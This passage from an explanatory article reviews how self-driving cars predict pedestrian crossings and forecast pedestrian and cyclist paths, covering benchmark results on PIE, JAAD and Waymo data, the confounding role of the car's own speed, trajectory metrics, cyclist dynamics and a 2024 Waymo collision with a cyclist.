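All these scores treat each half-second sample separately, but a car needs predictions that stay consistent as it approaches a pedestrian. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested this on PIE by counting a pedestrian as correctly predicted only if every prediction along their track was right. PCPA's accuracy was 86% on individual samples and 72% under the stricter rule. PedFormer, the best network they tested, fell from 89% to 80%. A planner that followed every change in these predictions would repeatedly brake and release.

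### Vision-language models

A vision-language model has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts, so it might recognise that someone is waiting for a gap even if few such people appear in PIE. However, general models haven't predicted crossing well without further training. According to Vinkestijn and You, earlier researchers found that GPT-4V did worse than specialised networks on JAAD. Another team found that such models' answers depended strongly on the car's speed when the prompt included it. Distant pedestrians are also a problem, because the model represents them with only a few pieces of image data.

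Developers have therefore begun to train these models on crossing clips. ViCross adapts a model with 7 billion parameters and varies the image resolution to keep the pedestrian recognisable. Like most specialised networks, it was designed for a warning time of two seconds or less. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that Vinkestijn and You surveyed, 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and seven reached four seconds. A model in Azarmi's thesis also predicts up to four seconds ahead, using views from several cameras. A separate mechanism in the thesis accumulates evidence over time, so the software can infer the pedestrian's intention earlier and with growing confidence.

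### Predicting four seconds ahead

In November 2026, Vinkestijn and You published GLANCE-LT, a system for predicting crossings two to four seconds ahead. They first compared crossers and non-crossers in PIE four seconds before the event. Movement towards the road barely differed between the two groups (38% against 30%). Head direction differed much more, with 73% of the crossers and 37% of the non-crossers having their heads turned to the road. Only 34% of the crossers were standing still, compared with 64% of the non-crossers. The difference in movement towards the road widened only in the last two seconds.

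GLANCE-LT combines two predictors that use the same half-second of video. One is a geometric network, either TrEP or PVIM. TrEP is a transformer that takes the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed as input, and it also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. PVIM adds two inputs, the pedestrian's distance and bearing from the car.

The other predictor is a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. The software arranges eight of the frames in a grid, draws a red box around the pedestrian in each, and adds a sentence about the car's recent speed. The prompt lists seven cues to check: head and gaze, waiting, movement, the crossing place, the traffic light, other people crossing, and the car's motion. The model must answer "yes" or "no". The software uses the probabilities of the two words rather than the word itself:

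q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The final score is βp + (1 − β)q, where *p* is the geometric network's probability and β sets the balance between *p* and *q*. The researchers adapted the vision-language model on PIE clips from two to four seconds before the event and retrained the competing networks on the same period. For every method, they chose the decision threshold on one half of the test samples and measured performance on the other half, then averaged the results over 20 random splits. The F1 scores and accuracies are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because a car can't tune its threshold on data from the street it is about to enter.

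The table gives the AUC on PIE and on JAAD-behaviour, which the researchers used only for testing.

| Method | PIE: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | JAAD: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| PVIM | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ViCross, as released | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
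| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model only | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On PIE, GLANCE-LT with TrEP had F1 scores of 0.78, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.66 at one, two, three and four seconds, compared with 0.75, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62 for TrEP alone. The clearest gain was at three seconds. At four seconds, the combined system was only 0.02 ahead of the best competing network, PVIM, which scored 0.64. The vision-language model alone did worse than TrEP at every horizon, probably in part because the researchers shrank each frame to 336 by 336 pixels to fit the computer's memory. At that size, a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, and a turned head may be impossible to make out.

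The combined system did better on some people who looked about to cross. One pedestrian in PIE waited at a crosswalk with their head turned toward the road and never crossed. Four seconds before the event, GLANCE-LT correctly predicted that the pedestrian would not cross, while every competing network predicted a crossing.

### Failure on a second dataset

The results in the right half of the table are more worrying than the differences in the left half. When predicting three and four seconds ahead, the geometric networks that did well on PIE performed close to chance on JAAD. JAAD has no speed readings, so Vinkestijn and You estimated the car's speed from the video. Those estimates are unlikely to explain the poor performance, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated and measured speeds.

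GLANCE-LT's vision-language model still had an AUC above 0.5 at every horizon, which suggests that some of what it uses carries over to other places. But JAAD has only 59 test samples at four seconds, about 20 of them crossers, so the AUC of 0.63 at that horizon has a standard error of roughly 0.08 and could easily be due to chance. The two-second AUC of 0.66 is more encouraging but would still be a poor basis for braking.

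Accuracy alone would not have shown that one method failed. After retraining, ViCross predicted almost no crossings on JAAD. It still had the highest accuracy in the comparison at four seconds, 70%, because 66% of the samples were pedestrians who did not cross.

Gesnouin and colleagues had already found the same problem when warning times were shorter. They trained eleven networks separately on PIE, JAAD-behaviour and JAAD-all, and tested each version on all three. Every network performed worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the proportion of crossers. The networks transferred well only from JAAD-all to JAAD-behaviour, which is a subset of JAAD-all.

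The ranking of the networks also changed. General video networks, first trained to recognise sports, did about as well on unfamiliar data as networks designed for crossing prediction. Even averaging the three versions of PCPA, each trained on a different dataset, gave an AUC of only 0.57 on JAAD-behaviour and 0.69 on PIE. A small improvement on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a network would predict crossings better in another city.

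The two datasets differ in lighting, in how large pedestrians appear and in where they stand in the frame. A network can learn patterns specific to Toronto's streets, or to one camera's position, that don't hold elsewhere. Companies with large fleets can train on far more varied recordings, so these results don't measure how well their cars predict crossings. But the results do mean that developers need to test on recordings from places absent from the training data, and that a car benefits from software that recognises unfamiliar scenes.

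### The car's own speed as a clue

Many of these networks also rely on the car's own speed, which has little to do with the pedestrian. Rasouli and Kotseruba divided PIE's test samples by this speed. The shares in the third column are calculated from their counts.

| Car's speed | Samples | Share followed by a crossing | PedFormer's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1,002 | 79% | 0.95 |
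| Up to 5 km/h | 359 | 47% | 0.88 |
| 5–10 km/h | 364 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 10–20 km/h | 835 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 20–30 km/h | 1,206 | 7% | 0.41 |
| Above 30 km/h | 692 | 4% | 0.16 |

Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and guessing scores roughly the share of pedestrians who cross. Scores in the last column therefore fall partly because a smaller share of pedestrians cross at higher vehicle speeds. Above 30 km/h (19 mph), PedFormer still did about four times better than guessing. But with a precision near 0.16, most of its alarms would be false at the speeds where a warning matters most.

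By these counts, a rule that predicted a crossing whenever the car was below 5 km/h, using no information about the pedestrian, would be right for 84% of the samples, with an F1 of 0.74. PCPA, which uses boxes, poses and images, was right for 86% in the same test, with the same F1.

Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, trained a model on the car's speed alone and also obtained an F1 of 0.74, with an AUC of 0.83. They conclude that such a model learns the driver's behaviour rather than the pedestrian's.

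People cross in front of slow cars for several reasons. Often the car is waiting at a red light. In PIE's test set, the light was red for the car in two-thirds of the crossing samples. In other cases, the driver has slowed after noticing someone approaching the kerb, so the car's speed already reflects the driver's own prediction. Pedestrians also wait for cars to slow before they step out. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) examined 284 real approaches in which a pedestrian entered the car's path. In 34% of them, the driver had slowed enough beforehand to lengthen the time to collision. No one can rerun those encounters with a driver who doesn't slow, so we can't tell from the recordings how often the driver anticipated the crossing and how often the pedestrian crossed because the car slowed.

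Azarmi and colleagues tested how much five networks depended on the car's speed by swapping speed readings between clips. The pedestrians' behavior and the networks' other inputs stayed the same. In clips where a pedestrian crossed in front of a slowing car, substituting readings from cars at constant speed lowered the networks' AUC by 12.8%. Giving non-crossers the readings of a slowing car lowered it by 7.8%.

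The networks also did badly when the usual pattern did not hold. In 17 samples, a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating, and the five networks identified between 2 and 7 of these pedestrians. In another 28, the driver had a green light and was turning into a road that someone was crossing, and the networks identified between 6 and 13 of them. There are few such samples, but these are the encounters where it matters most that a prediction doesn't depend on the car's own motion.

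Later networks also depend on the car's motion. When Li, Zhong and Müller removed it from their transformer, accuracy on PIE fell from 90% to 83%. Removing the pedestrian's behaviour, including gaze and gestures, lowered accuracy only to 88%.

In GLANCE-LT, Vinkestijn and You retrained the vision-language model with different cues in the prompt, keeping the images in every version. The table gives each version's F1 score on the PIE dataset.

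| Cues in the prompt | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Head and gaze only | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Traffic light only | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Car speed only | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| All seven | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| All except car speed | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Car speed alone gave a higher F1 than all seven cues together at every horizon. By AUC, speed was the best single cue at one to three seconds, and the traffic light was slightly better at four. Removing head and gaze from the full prompt left F1 at four seconds unchanged at 0.55. Head direction clearly differs between pedestrians who cross and those who don't, but this experiment gives little evidence that the model's success depends on it. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

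Hiding the speed reading doesn't remove the problem, because the bounding boxes contain much of the same information. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car at 25 mph appears about 23% taller after half a second, but stays the same size if the car is stationary. A network given only the boxes can therefore infer whether the driver has stopped. The car's motion can also mislead the network directly. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a failure in which the approaching camera made a standing pedestrian seem to drift against the background, and the network predicted that the pedestrian was starting to walk.

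Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the car and pedestrian were getting closer. For pedestrians crossing in front of slowing cars, swapping this measure's readings between clips reduced AUC by 6.9%, compared with 12.8% for speed. But the networks' overall scores did not improve, and the new measure still depends partly on the driver's decisions.

Using the car's speed to predict whether a pedestrian will cross can become circular in a self-driving car. The human drivers in the recordings chose their speed after looking at the pedestrian, whereas a self-driving car's planner chooses it after receiving the prediction. If the car holds 25 mph because the predicted risk is low, the steady speed lowers the next prediction, even if the pedestrian has begun to turn towards the road, and this can lead to a miss. If the car slows for another reason, such as a speed bump, the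 predictor may raise its estimate for everyone nearby, creating a false alarm that causes the planner to slow further.

Removing all information about the car would also be a mistake, because pedestrians respond to the car. The planner needs to estimate how likely the person is to cross if the car holds its speed or if it slows, which requires predicting the effect of the car's choice. A network trained on PIE instead learns how often people crossed when human drivers happened to be going at each speed. These probabilities can differ greatly when drivers slow because they expect someone to cross.

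A fairer test would have the predictor and planner drive a simulated car among pedestrians who react to it. Researchers using recordings can at least report results separately for cars that did not slow, but there is little data for this. PIE's test set has only 25 crossing samples from cars travelling above 30 km/h, and some of those are overlapping clips that may show the same person.

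## Forecasting the paths of pedestrians and cyclists

A crossing probability doesn't specify when or where the person will be in the road. Suppose two people start crossing at the same moment from 2 metres outside a lane 3.5 metres wide, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph. A perfect crossing predictor would give both of them a probability of 100%. The car would reach their path in 3.6 seconds. One person walks at 1.4 m/s and is in the lane from 1.4 to 3.9 seconds, so the car has to slow down. The other runs at 3 m/s and has left the lane after 1.8 seconds, so the car can carry on.

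The yes-or-no question suits cyclists even less, because most are already in the road, riding in the same direction as the car. The planner needs a prediction of whether a cyclist will stay on course, move out by a metre or turn. It therefore uses trajectory forecasts for both pedestrians and cyclists.

### Constant velocity

The simplest forecast assumes that people keep their present speed and direction. If *p* is a person's position and *v* their velocity, their position after *t* seconds is

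p(t) = p + v·t

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared the constant velocity formula with neural networks of the time. They used ETH and UCY, two standard datasets with 1,950 pedestrians filmed in places such as university campuses and pedestrian streets. Each method received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on a fifth.

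The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the true one, averaged over all time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step.

| Method | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, a recurrent network | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM, a recurrent network that also uses nearby pedestrians | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
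| Constant acceleration | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |

The formula did better than both networks, although it uses only the last two positions. To find out why, Schöller and colleagues shortened a network's record of past movement to a single step, which did not make its forecasts worse. Adding information about the 12 nearest people did not help either, even when it included their true future positions. The networks had also learned the layout of their training scenes. In four scenes most people walked horizontally across the picture, and in the fifth, outside a hotel, most walked vertically. A simple network had an ADE of 1.59 metres there. Training it on relative movements, with the paths rotated at random, cut the error to 0.30 metres.

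These results don't carry over directly to the kerb. Most people in the recordings were walking steadily, with no cars to wait for. A person standing at the kerb has zero velocity, so the formula forecasts that they will stand there forever. That forecast would be right for most people standing there but wrong for everyone who steps out. Those errors barely change an average over all pedestrians.

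Constant-velocity prediction is still used where a quick estimate is enough. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that applies it to people walking in straight lines. For self-driving cars, it is mainly useful as a baseline that more complicated forecasters should beat.

### Forces, destinations and weighted paths

One way to improve on a straight line is to treat the influences on a walker as forces. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey, describes how researchers extend physics-based models in this way. In the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, a pedestrian's acceleration is

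dv/dt = (v* − v)/τ + Σ f

Here *v** is the velocity the person wants, *τ* is the time they take to adjust, and each *f* is a push away from another person or an obstacle, which grows as the distance shrinks. Someone who wants to walk at 1.4 m/s, is walking at 1.0 m/s and has a *τ* of 0.5 seconds speeds up at 0.8 m/s². If a slower walker is just ahead, the push from that person cancels some of the acceleration or turns it sideways. The software calculates the forces, moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second and repeats. The model handles people avoiding one another well enough, but it takes *v** as an input, and *v** depends on where the person is going.

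Goal-conditioned models estimate the destination first and then fill in a path to it. *Understanding Interaction as You Need* (Yu, Yu and Qiu, 2026) combines this with a learned version of the forces between people. Its network maps where the pedestrian might be at each future moment, ignoring everyone else. It then compares that map with other people's maps, gives each pair a number between −1 (repulsion) and 1 (attraction), and corrects the maps accordingly. The software takes the most probable end point as one goal, then samples many other candidates from the map, groups them into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as another goal. Before grouping, it discards any point whose probability is less than 1% of the highest on the map. This removes noise, but it could also remove the only end point on the far side of the road.

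Most of today's forecasting models in self-driving cars are transformers. One example is *PlanTRansformer*, or PTR (Selzer and Flohr, 2026), which builds on an older network called MTR. It takes in one second of movement for every tracked road user, along with a map divided into short lines for lanes, kerbs and crosswalks. It uses attention to relate each road user to the others and to the nearest pieces of map. It then produces 64 candidate paths, each eight seconds long and with a score, and keeps six. To avoid near-duplicates, it drops any path that ends within 2.5 metres of a higher-scoring one.

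That distance is sensible for cars on a wide junction, but it's large for someone at the kerb. A path where the person stays put counts as a duplicate of one where they step 2 metres into the road and stop, perhaps to look for a bus. If staying put scores higher, the planner never receives the other path.

Many networks predict several candidate paths and score each one. Each training example records only the one path the person took, so developers usually adjust only the candidate closest to it. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports that this "winner-take-all" training may lead the network to neglect other plausible futures or give high scores to two nearly identical paths. It proposes generating the paths in order, so that each depends on the ones before it, and rewarding the earliest one that comes close enough to the path the person took. This encourages the network to make later paths different.

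Forecasting each road user separately can also produce impossible combinations, such as a cyclist and a car that both go first. If five road users have six possible paths each, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Newer networks therefore forecast a handful of complete scenes, each with one path per road user and a single score for the whole scene. *PV-WM* (2026) points out that such forecasters, whatever their design, represent a pedestrian as one moving object without limbs. Unless developers add posture as an input, the forecaster has no information about the turned shoulders and forward lean that can precede a step.

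### What the error measures leave out

A forecaster that offers several paths needs a different kind of score, and the usual choice is the best-of-k error. The tester calculates the error of all *k* paths and keeps only the smallest, giving the measures minADE and minFDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the *k* paths comes close enough. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), for example, counts a miss when the best of 20 paths ends more than 2 metres from the true position. (This kind of miss is a forecasting error, so a car can still react in time to the person concerned.)

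The following invented forecast gives three possible paths for a pedestrian at the kerb, who actually walks straight into the road at 1.4 m/s. The errors are for the predicted positions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Forecast path | Probability | Errors at 1, 2 and 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 90% | 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 m | 2.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Walks along the pavement at 1.4 m/s | 9% | 2.0, 4.0, 5.9 m | 4.0 m | 5.9 m |
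| Crosses at 1.3 m/s | 1% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |

The best-of-3 ADE is 0.2 metres, the FDE is 0.3 metres, and there is no miss. These scores are excellent, but the forecast gives the planner a 99% probability that the road will stay clear. Weighting the three ADEs by their probabilities gives 2.9 metres, which more fairly describes the forecast the planner received.

Best-of-k also rewards a forecaster for spreading its guesses. Schöller and colleagues showed this by adding random changes of direction to the constant-velocity forecast and drawing 20 paths for each person. The changes contained no information about which way anyone would turn, yet the best of the 20 paths had an average ADE of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN, a neural network designed to produce varied paths.

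Waymo's public benchmark, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, adds a measure that accounts for the scores. As Waymo's *Motion Prediction* explains, the tester sorts the forecasts by score and works out the precision and recall at each point in the list. A path that matches the truth counts as a true positive, and any other path counts as a false positive. The tester does this separately for eight kinds of movement, such as going straight, turning left and standing still, then averages the results to get the mean average precision (mAP). In the example above, the correct path would rank below many wrong ones and add little to the mAP.

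mAP is an improvement on best-of-k errors, but it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Squaring every score, which would turn 10% into 1%, would leave mAP unchanged. The planner needs calibrated probabilities, and neither metric measures calibration.

### How cyclists move

A cyclist at 5 m/s (11 mph) covers in one second what a pedestrian covers in three and a half. They also have to steer. Engineers often describe a bicycle with the equation

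dφ/dt = (v/L)·tan δ

where *φ* is the direction of travel, *v* the speed, *L* the length of the bicycle and *δ* the steering angle. A fast bicycle can't turn tightly because the rider has to lean. The sideways acceleration in a turn of radius *r* is v²/r. If a rider accepts 2.5 m/s², the tightest turn has a radius of 10 metres at 5 m/s and 2.5 metres at half that speed.

These limits make cyclists easier to forecast than pedestrians over a very short time and harder over a longer one. If the rider can also brake at 3 m/s², after one second they will be between 3.5 and 5 metres further along and no more than 1.2 metres to either side. After three seconds, they could have stopped 4 metres ahead, ridden on for 15 metres or turned and ended up 9 metres to one side. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s stays within 4.2 metres of where they started in that time. In *Great GATsBi*, Riehl, El-Baklish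 and colleagues (2025) describe cyclists as a mixture of vehicles and pedestrians, because they have the dynamics of a vehicle but keep less strictly to lanes and can change direction suddenly.

Parked cars cause many of these changes. If a van is parked at the kerb 25 metres ahead of a cyclist, the constant-velocity path hits it after five seconds. The rider will have to move out by perhaps 1.5 metres, and a forecaster that receives the van's position can learn to predict that. The timing is harder to predict, because some riders drift out early, while others look over their shoulder, let the car behind pass and swing out at the last moment.

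An opening door gives much less notice. Suppose one opens 8 metres in front of the cyclist. With a reaction time of one second, the rider travels 5 metres before braking and needs another 4 metres to stop, so they can't stop in time and will probably swerve into the lane. Their earlier path gives no sign of the swerve. The only early clue is a person sitting in the parked car, whom the sensors may not detect.

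Cyclists also follow traffic rules less uniformly than drivers do. Selzer and Flohr mention this "mixed road compliance" as a reason to treat cyclists separately from vehicles. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who brakes gently for a red light, at 2 m/s², needs only about 6 metres to stop. Ten metres from the line, a cyclist who will stop can still be moving exactly like one who will ride through, and may continue to do so for another three-quarters of a second. If the forecaster has learned mainly from cars that a red light means stopping, it will underestimate the probability that the cyclist rides through the junction.

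The most difficult manoeuvre for a car behind a cyclist is a turn across the car's path. Where traffic keeps right, a cyclist near the right-hand edge who wants to turn left must first cross the whole lane. A rider turning with a radius of 10 metres moves sideways by only 0.3 metres in the first half-second. That is not much more than the error in the position measurements, so the software needs another sign that the turn is coming.

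### Using a raised arm to predict a turn

Kooij, Flohr and colleagues (2019), in *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics*, built a forecaster around such signs. Its starting point is an older method, the switching linear dynamical system, which assumes that a person moves in one of a few modes. A pedestrian might be walking or standing, and a cyclist might be riding straight or turning. Each mode *m* has its own rule for getting from one position and velocity, *x*, to the next:

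xₜ₊₁ = Aₘxₜ + noise

The software compares recent measurements with each rule's predictions to calculate how probable each mode is. It also needs the probability of a switch between modes, such as from riding straight to turning, which the older method treats as constant. The forecaster can therefore detect a turn only after the cyclist has moved far enough for the "turning" rule to fit better.

Kooij and colleagues made the probability of a switch depend on the context. Their software takes cues from the fixed surroundings, such as the distance to the kerb or junction, from other traffic, such as an approaching car, and from the person's own actions, such as a raised arm. Because cues detected by camera can be wrong, the software treats the context as uncertain. It combines all these quantities in a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that it updates with every frame.

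In a simplified example with invented numbers, a cyclist is close to a junction and the software works in steps of 0.1 seconds. The older method uses a constant switching probability of 1% per step, so the chance of a turn within one second is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, whether or not the cyclist has an arm out. The context-based version uses 20% per step if the cyclist has an arm out and 0.1% if they don't, which makes the chance of a turn within one second about 89% or 1%.

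The software still has to decide whether the arm is out. Suppose that 20% of cyclists at this junction signal, and that the camera software reports a raised arm for 80% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. After one such report, the probability that the arm is really raised is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

and the chance of a turn within the next second is 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 72%. The cyclist hasn't yet moved sideways at all.

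If the camera software detects no raised arm, the same calculation gives about a 5% chance of a turn, half the figure the older method would have used. The context-based forecaster is therefore slower to predict turns by the many cyclists who don't signal.

On stereo video from a moving car, the context-based forecasts were more accurate one second ahead than the older method's, and slightly better than those of a competing method that needed more computation. One second is too short for an emergency stop from 25 mph, but it may be enough when the car only has to slow to the cyclist's speed.

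People chose the modes and cues in this model, so an engineer can check why it predicted a turn. But a cyclist may do something that none of the modes covers. In *Crafted vs Learned Representations in Predictive Models*, Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021) compared a network of this type with a recurrent neural network, which learns its own internal representation of the cyclist. *Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) combines the two ideas in software that learns the modes from unlabeled recordings and can switch modes partway through a forecast. This suits a cyclist who rides straight for two seconds and then moves out around a van, whereas many forecasting models apply one intention to the whole path.

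### Learned forecasters for cyclists

Great GATsBi, by Riehl and colleagues, is one of the few recent forecasters designed for bicycles. It starts with four simple physical forecasts, including constant velocity and the steering equation above, and a network learns how to combine them. A second network processes data on up to five other cyclists within 20 metres. It gives recent positions more weight than old ones and uses constant velocity to estimate the neighbours' next positions. The software merges the two results into a single spread of possible paths.

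Riehl and colleagues tested it on more than 25 volunteers who rode around a circular track while a drone filmed them. The table gives the average displacement error in metres for forecasts of one to four seconds.

| Method | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Steering equation alone | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 1.63 |
| Social LSTM, designed for pedestrians | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
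| Great GATsBi | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

At four seconds, Great GATsBi's error was 20% lower than that of constant velocity. The steering equation did much worse, probably because it extends a brief wobble of the handlebars into a long curve. Great GATsBi's advantage over the pedestrian network was small. Their ADEs at four seconds differed by 0.07 metres, while Great GATsBi's own result varied by about 0.10 metres between splits of the data. The two networks had nearly the same final error, 2.4 metres, which is enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane.

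These errors are for a single average path, so they aren't made to look smaller by counting only the best of several predictions, as best-of-k does. But if a cyclist could pass a slower rider on either the left or the right, the average path goes through the slower rider.

The track had no junctions, parked cars, traffic lights or motor traffic, all of which make cyclists hard to forecast in a city. Riehl and colleagues left out the road layout on purpose because they wanted to study how riders influence one another. They acknowledge that most fatal crashes happen at junctions and with larger vehicles such as trucks. The dataset also has only 16,054 observations, which at 25 per second add up to less than 11 minutes of riding by one person. But Riehl and colleagues found that some of the older datasets are also small, some have too few frames per second, and some lack the information needed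 to convert positions in the image into metres.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers ordinary streets and is far larger. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but researchers can still submit results to Waymo's leaderboards. One of the dataset's tests uses pairs of road users who affect each other and counts a forecast as correct only if it is close for both. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* explains that each pair belongs to the class of its rarer member and that cyclists are the rarest, so the "cyclist" class includes pairs of a cyclist and a car.

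Wizwand's *Joint Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) (val)*, a page of benchmark results, lists the scores that Selzer and Flohr obtained in February 2026 for PTR and a retrained MTR. Most of the cyclist figures below are calculated from the averages over the three classes.

| Class of pair | minADE, PTR | minADE, MTR | Miss rate, PTR | Miss rate, MTR | mAP, PTR | mAP, MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
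| Vehicles only | 0.96 m | 1.01 m | 39% | 39% | 31 | 30 |
| With a pedestrian | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 40% | 41% | 22 | 22 |
| With a cyclist | 1.14 m | 1.11 m | 56% | 55% | 12 | 12 |

For more than half of the pairs with a cyclist, none of the six forecasts was close enough. The mAP for these pairs was well under half of the mAP for vehicles, so the forecasters were also poor at ranking the right path first. PTR improved on the older MTR network mainly for vehicles. For cyclists, its distance errors were slightly larger than MTR's, but the difference could be due to chance because it is small and each network was trained only once.

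Speed doesn't fully explain the difference. Faster road users travel further in eight seconds, which makes errors in metres larger, but Waymo widens its tolerance with speed to allow for this. A cyclist who starts at 5 m/s gets a tolerance more than a third wider than a pedestrian at walking pace does. Vehicles often travel faster still, yet forecasts miss them much less often, though vehicles also keep to lanes and are much more common in the dataset.

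PTR's design may also contribute to the gap. For vehicles, it uses categories such as "left turn" and "straight", with typical end points for each. Selzer and Flohr put pedestrians and cyclists in a single category, "vulnerable road user", with no such divisions, because their movements are less constrained. The design therefore does little to help the network distinguish a cyclist who turns left from one who continues straight. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from the cyclists' behaviour, how much from the small number of examples and how much from the design.

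Robotaxi companies may do better with their own, larger datasets. The public results are still a reason not to judge a forecaster by its average score over all road users, because forecasts can improve for vehicles and pedestrians without improving for cyclists.

### The San Francisco collision of February 2024

A forecaster can only predict the path of someone the car has detected. On 6 February 2024, at about 3 p.m., a driverless Waymo car carrying passengers hit a cyclist at 17th and Mississippi Streets in San Francisco. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024), the car had stopped completely at the four-way intersection, and a large truck came through from the opposite direction. When the car moved forward at its turn, a cyclist was following close behind the truck, hidden from the car.

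CarAdvice's *Google autonomous robo-taxi injures cyclist, sparking review* reported that the cyclist turned left into the car's path. Waymo said that a truck had hidden the cyclist, and that the car braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible but could not avoid the collision. The description of the truck and the hidden cyclist is Waymo's own account, and Mission Local also attributed it to the company. The cyclist had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxi collides with bicyclist in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighborhood* reported that no passengers were hurt and that the police were still investigating the cause. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also reviewed the crash.

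If the account is right, the car was tracking the truck but not the cyclist when it set off, so the forecast did not include the cyclist and the planner could not weigh the cyclist's left turn against other paths. The car's low speed gave only limited protection. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 10 mph needs about 3.7 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop, and a cyclist at 5 m/s rides nearly 6 metres in that time. Even after coming into view, the cyclist could have been in front of the car before the forecaster had the one second of observed movement that PTR expects.

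## Why rare movements are poorly learned, and what training methods do about it

Cyclists are harder to forecast than cars partly because datasets contain fewer of them. The shortage is worse for unusual movements. A dataset may contain thousands of clips of people walking straight across a road but only a handful of clips of people tripping halfway.

### Why training neglects rare movements

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, across all the examples. Suppose a million examples include ten of one rare movement, and the network's loss is 5 on each of those ten and 0.1 on each of the others. Developers can make the rare examples count for more by multiplying their loss by a weight. The table gives the totals for these invented numbers.

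| Weight on each rare example | Total loss, ordinary examples | Total loss, rare examples | Rare examples' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reweighting) | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 98% |

Without reweighting, forecasting all ten rare examples perfectly would lower the total loss by 50. Reducing the loss on ordinary examples, in which people walk straight ahead, by only 0.1% would lower the total by 100, twice as much. Networks also learn from small batches of examples. With 256 examples per batch, the rare movement appears in about one batch in 390, and the adjustments from the batches in between can undo what the network learned from it.

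A weight of 2,000 makes the ten examples count as much as all the others together, but it adds no information. The ten might include a child chasing a ball, an adult running for a bus and someone jumping over a puddle, all at different speeds and in different light. A large network can memorise ten clips without learning anything that helps with an eleventh. Weighting also inflates the estimated probability of the rare movement. If the true chance is 0.1%, a weight of 2,000 pushes the network's estimate to about 67%, so developers have to recalibrate the estimates before the planner uses them.

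Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that rarity is the underlying cause of many problems in self-driving, from perception and prediction to decision-making and safety testing. *Nature Communications* published a version of the paper in 2024. Its mathematical appendix compares two ways of estimating an average, such as the average adjustment that a set of examples calls for. One way uses every example. The other counts only the safety-critical examples and sets the rest to zero. If the routine examples cancel out on average, both estimates have the same expected value, but the routine examples add random noise to the estimate that includes them. When routine and critical contributions are also similar in size, and *ρ* is the share of examples that are critical,

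variance (critical only) ≤ ρ × variance (all examples)

If one example in 100,000 is critical, an estimate that uses all the data needs at least 100,000 times as many examples to be as precise as one that uses only critical examples. Collecting more ordinary driving data therefore improves the estimate very slowly. Concentrating on the critical examples is far more efficient, but requires first identifying them.

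### Movements that break a forecast

Children who dart into the road leave a car the least time to react. A child running at 3 m/s covers the 2 metres from the kerb to the car's path in 0.7 seconds, half the time an adult takes at walking pace. The car has even less time if something hides the child, as a parked vehicle did before a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026.

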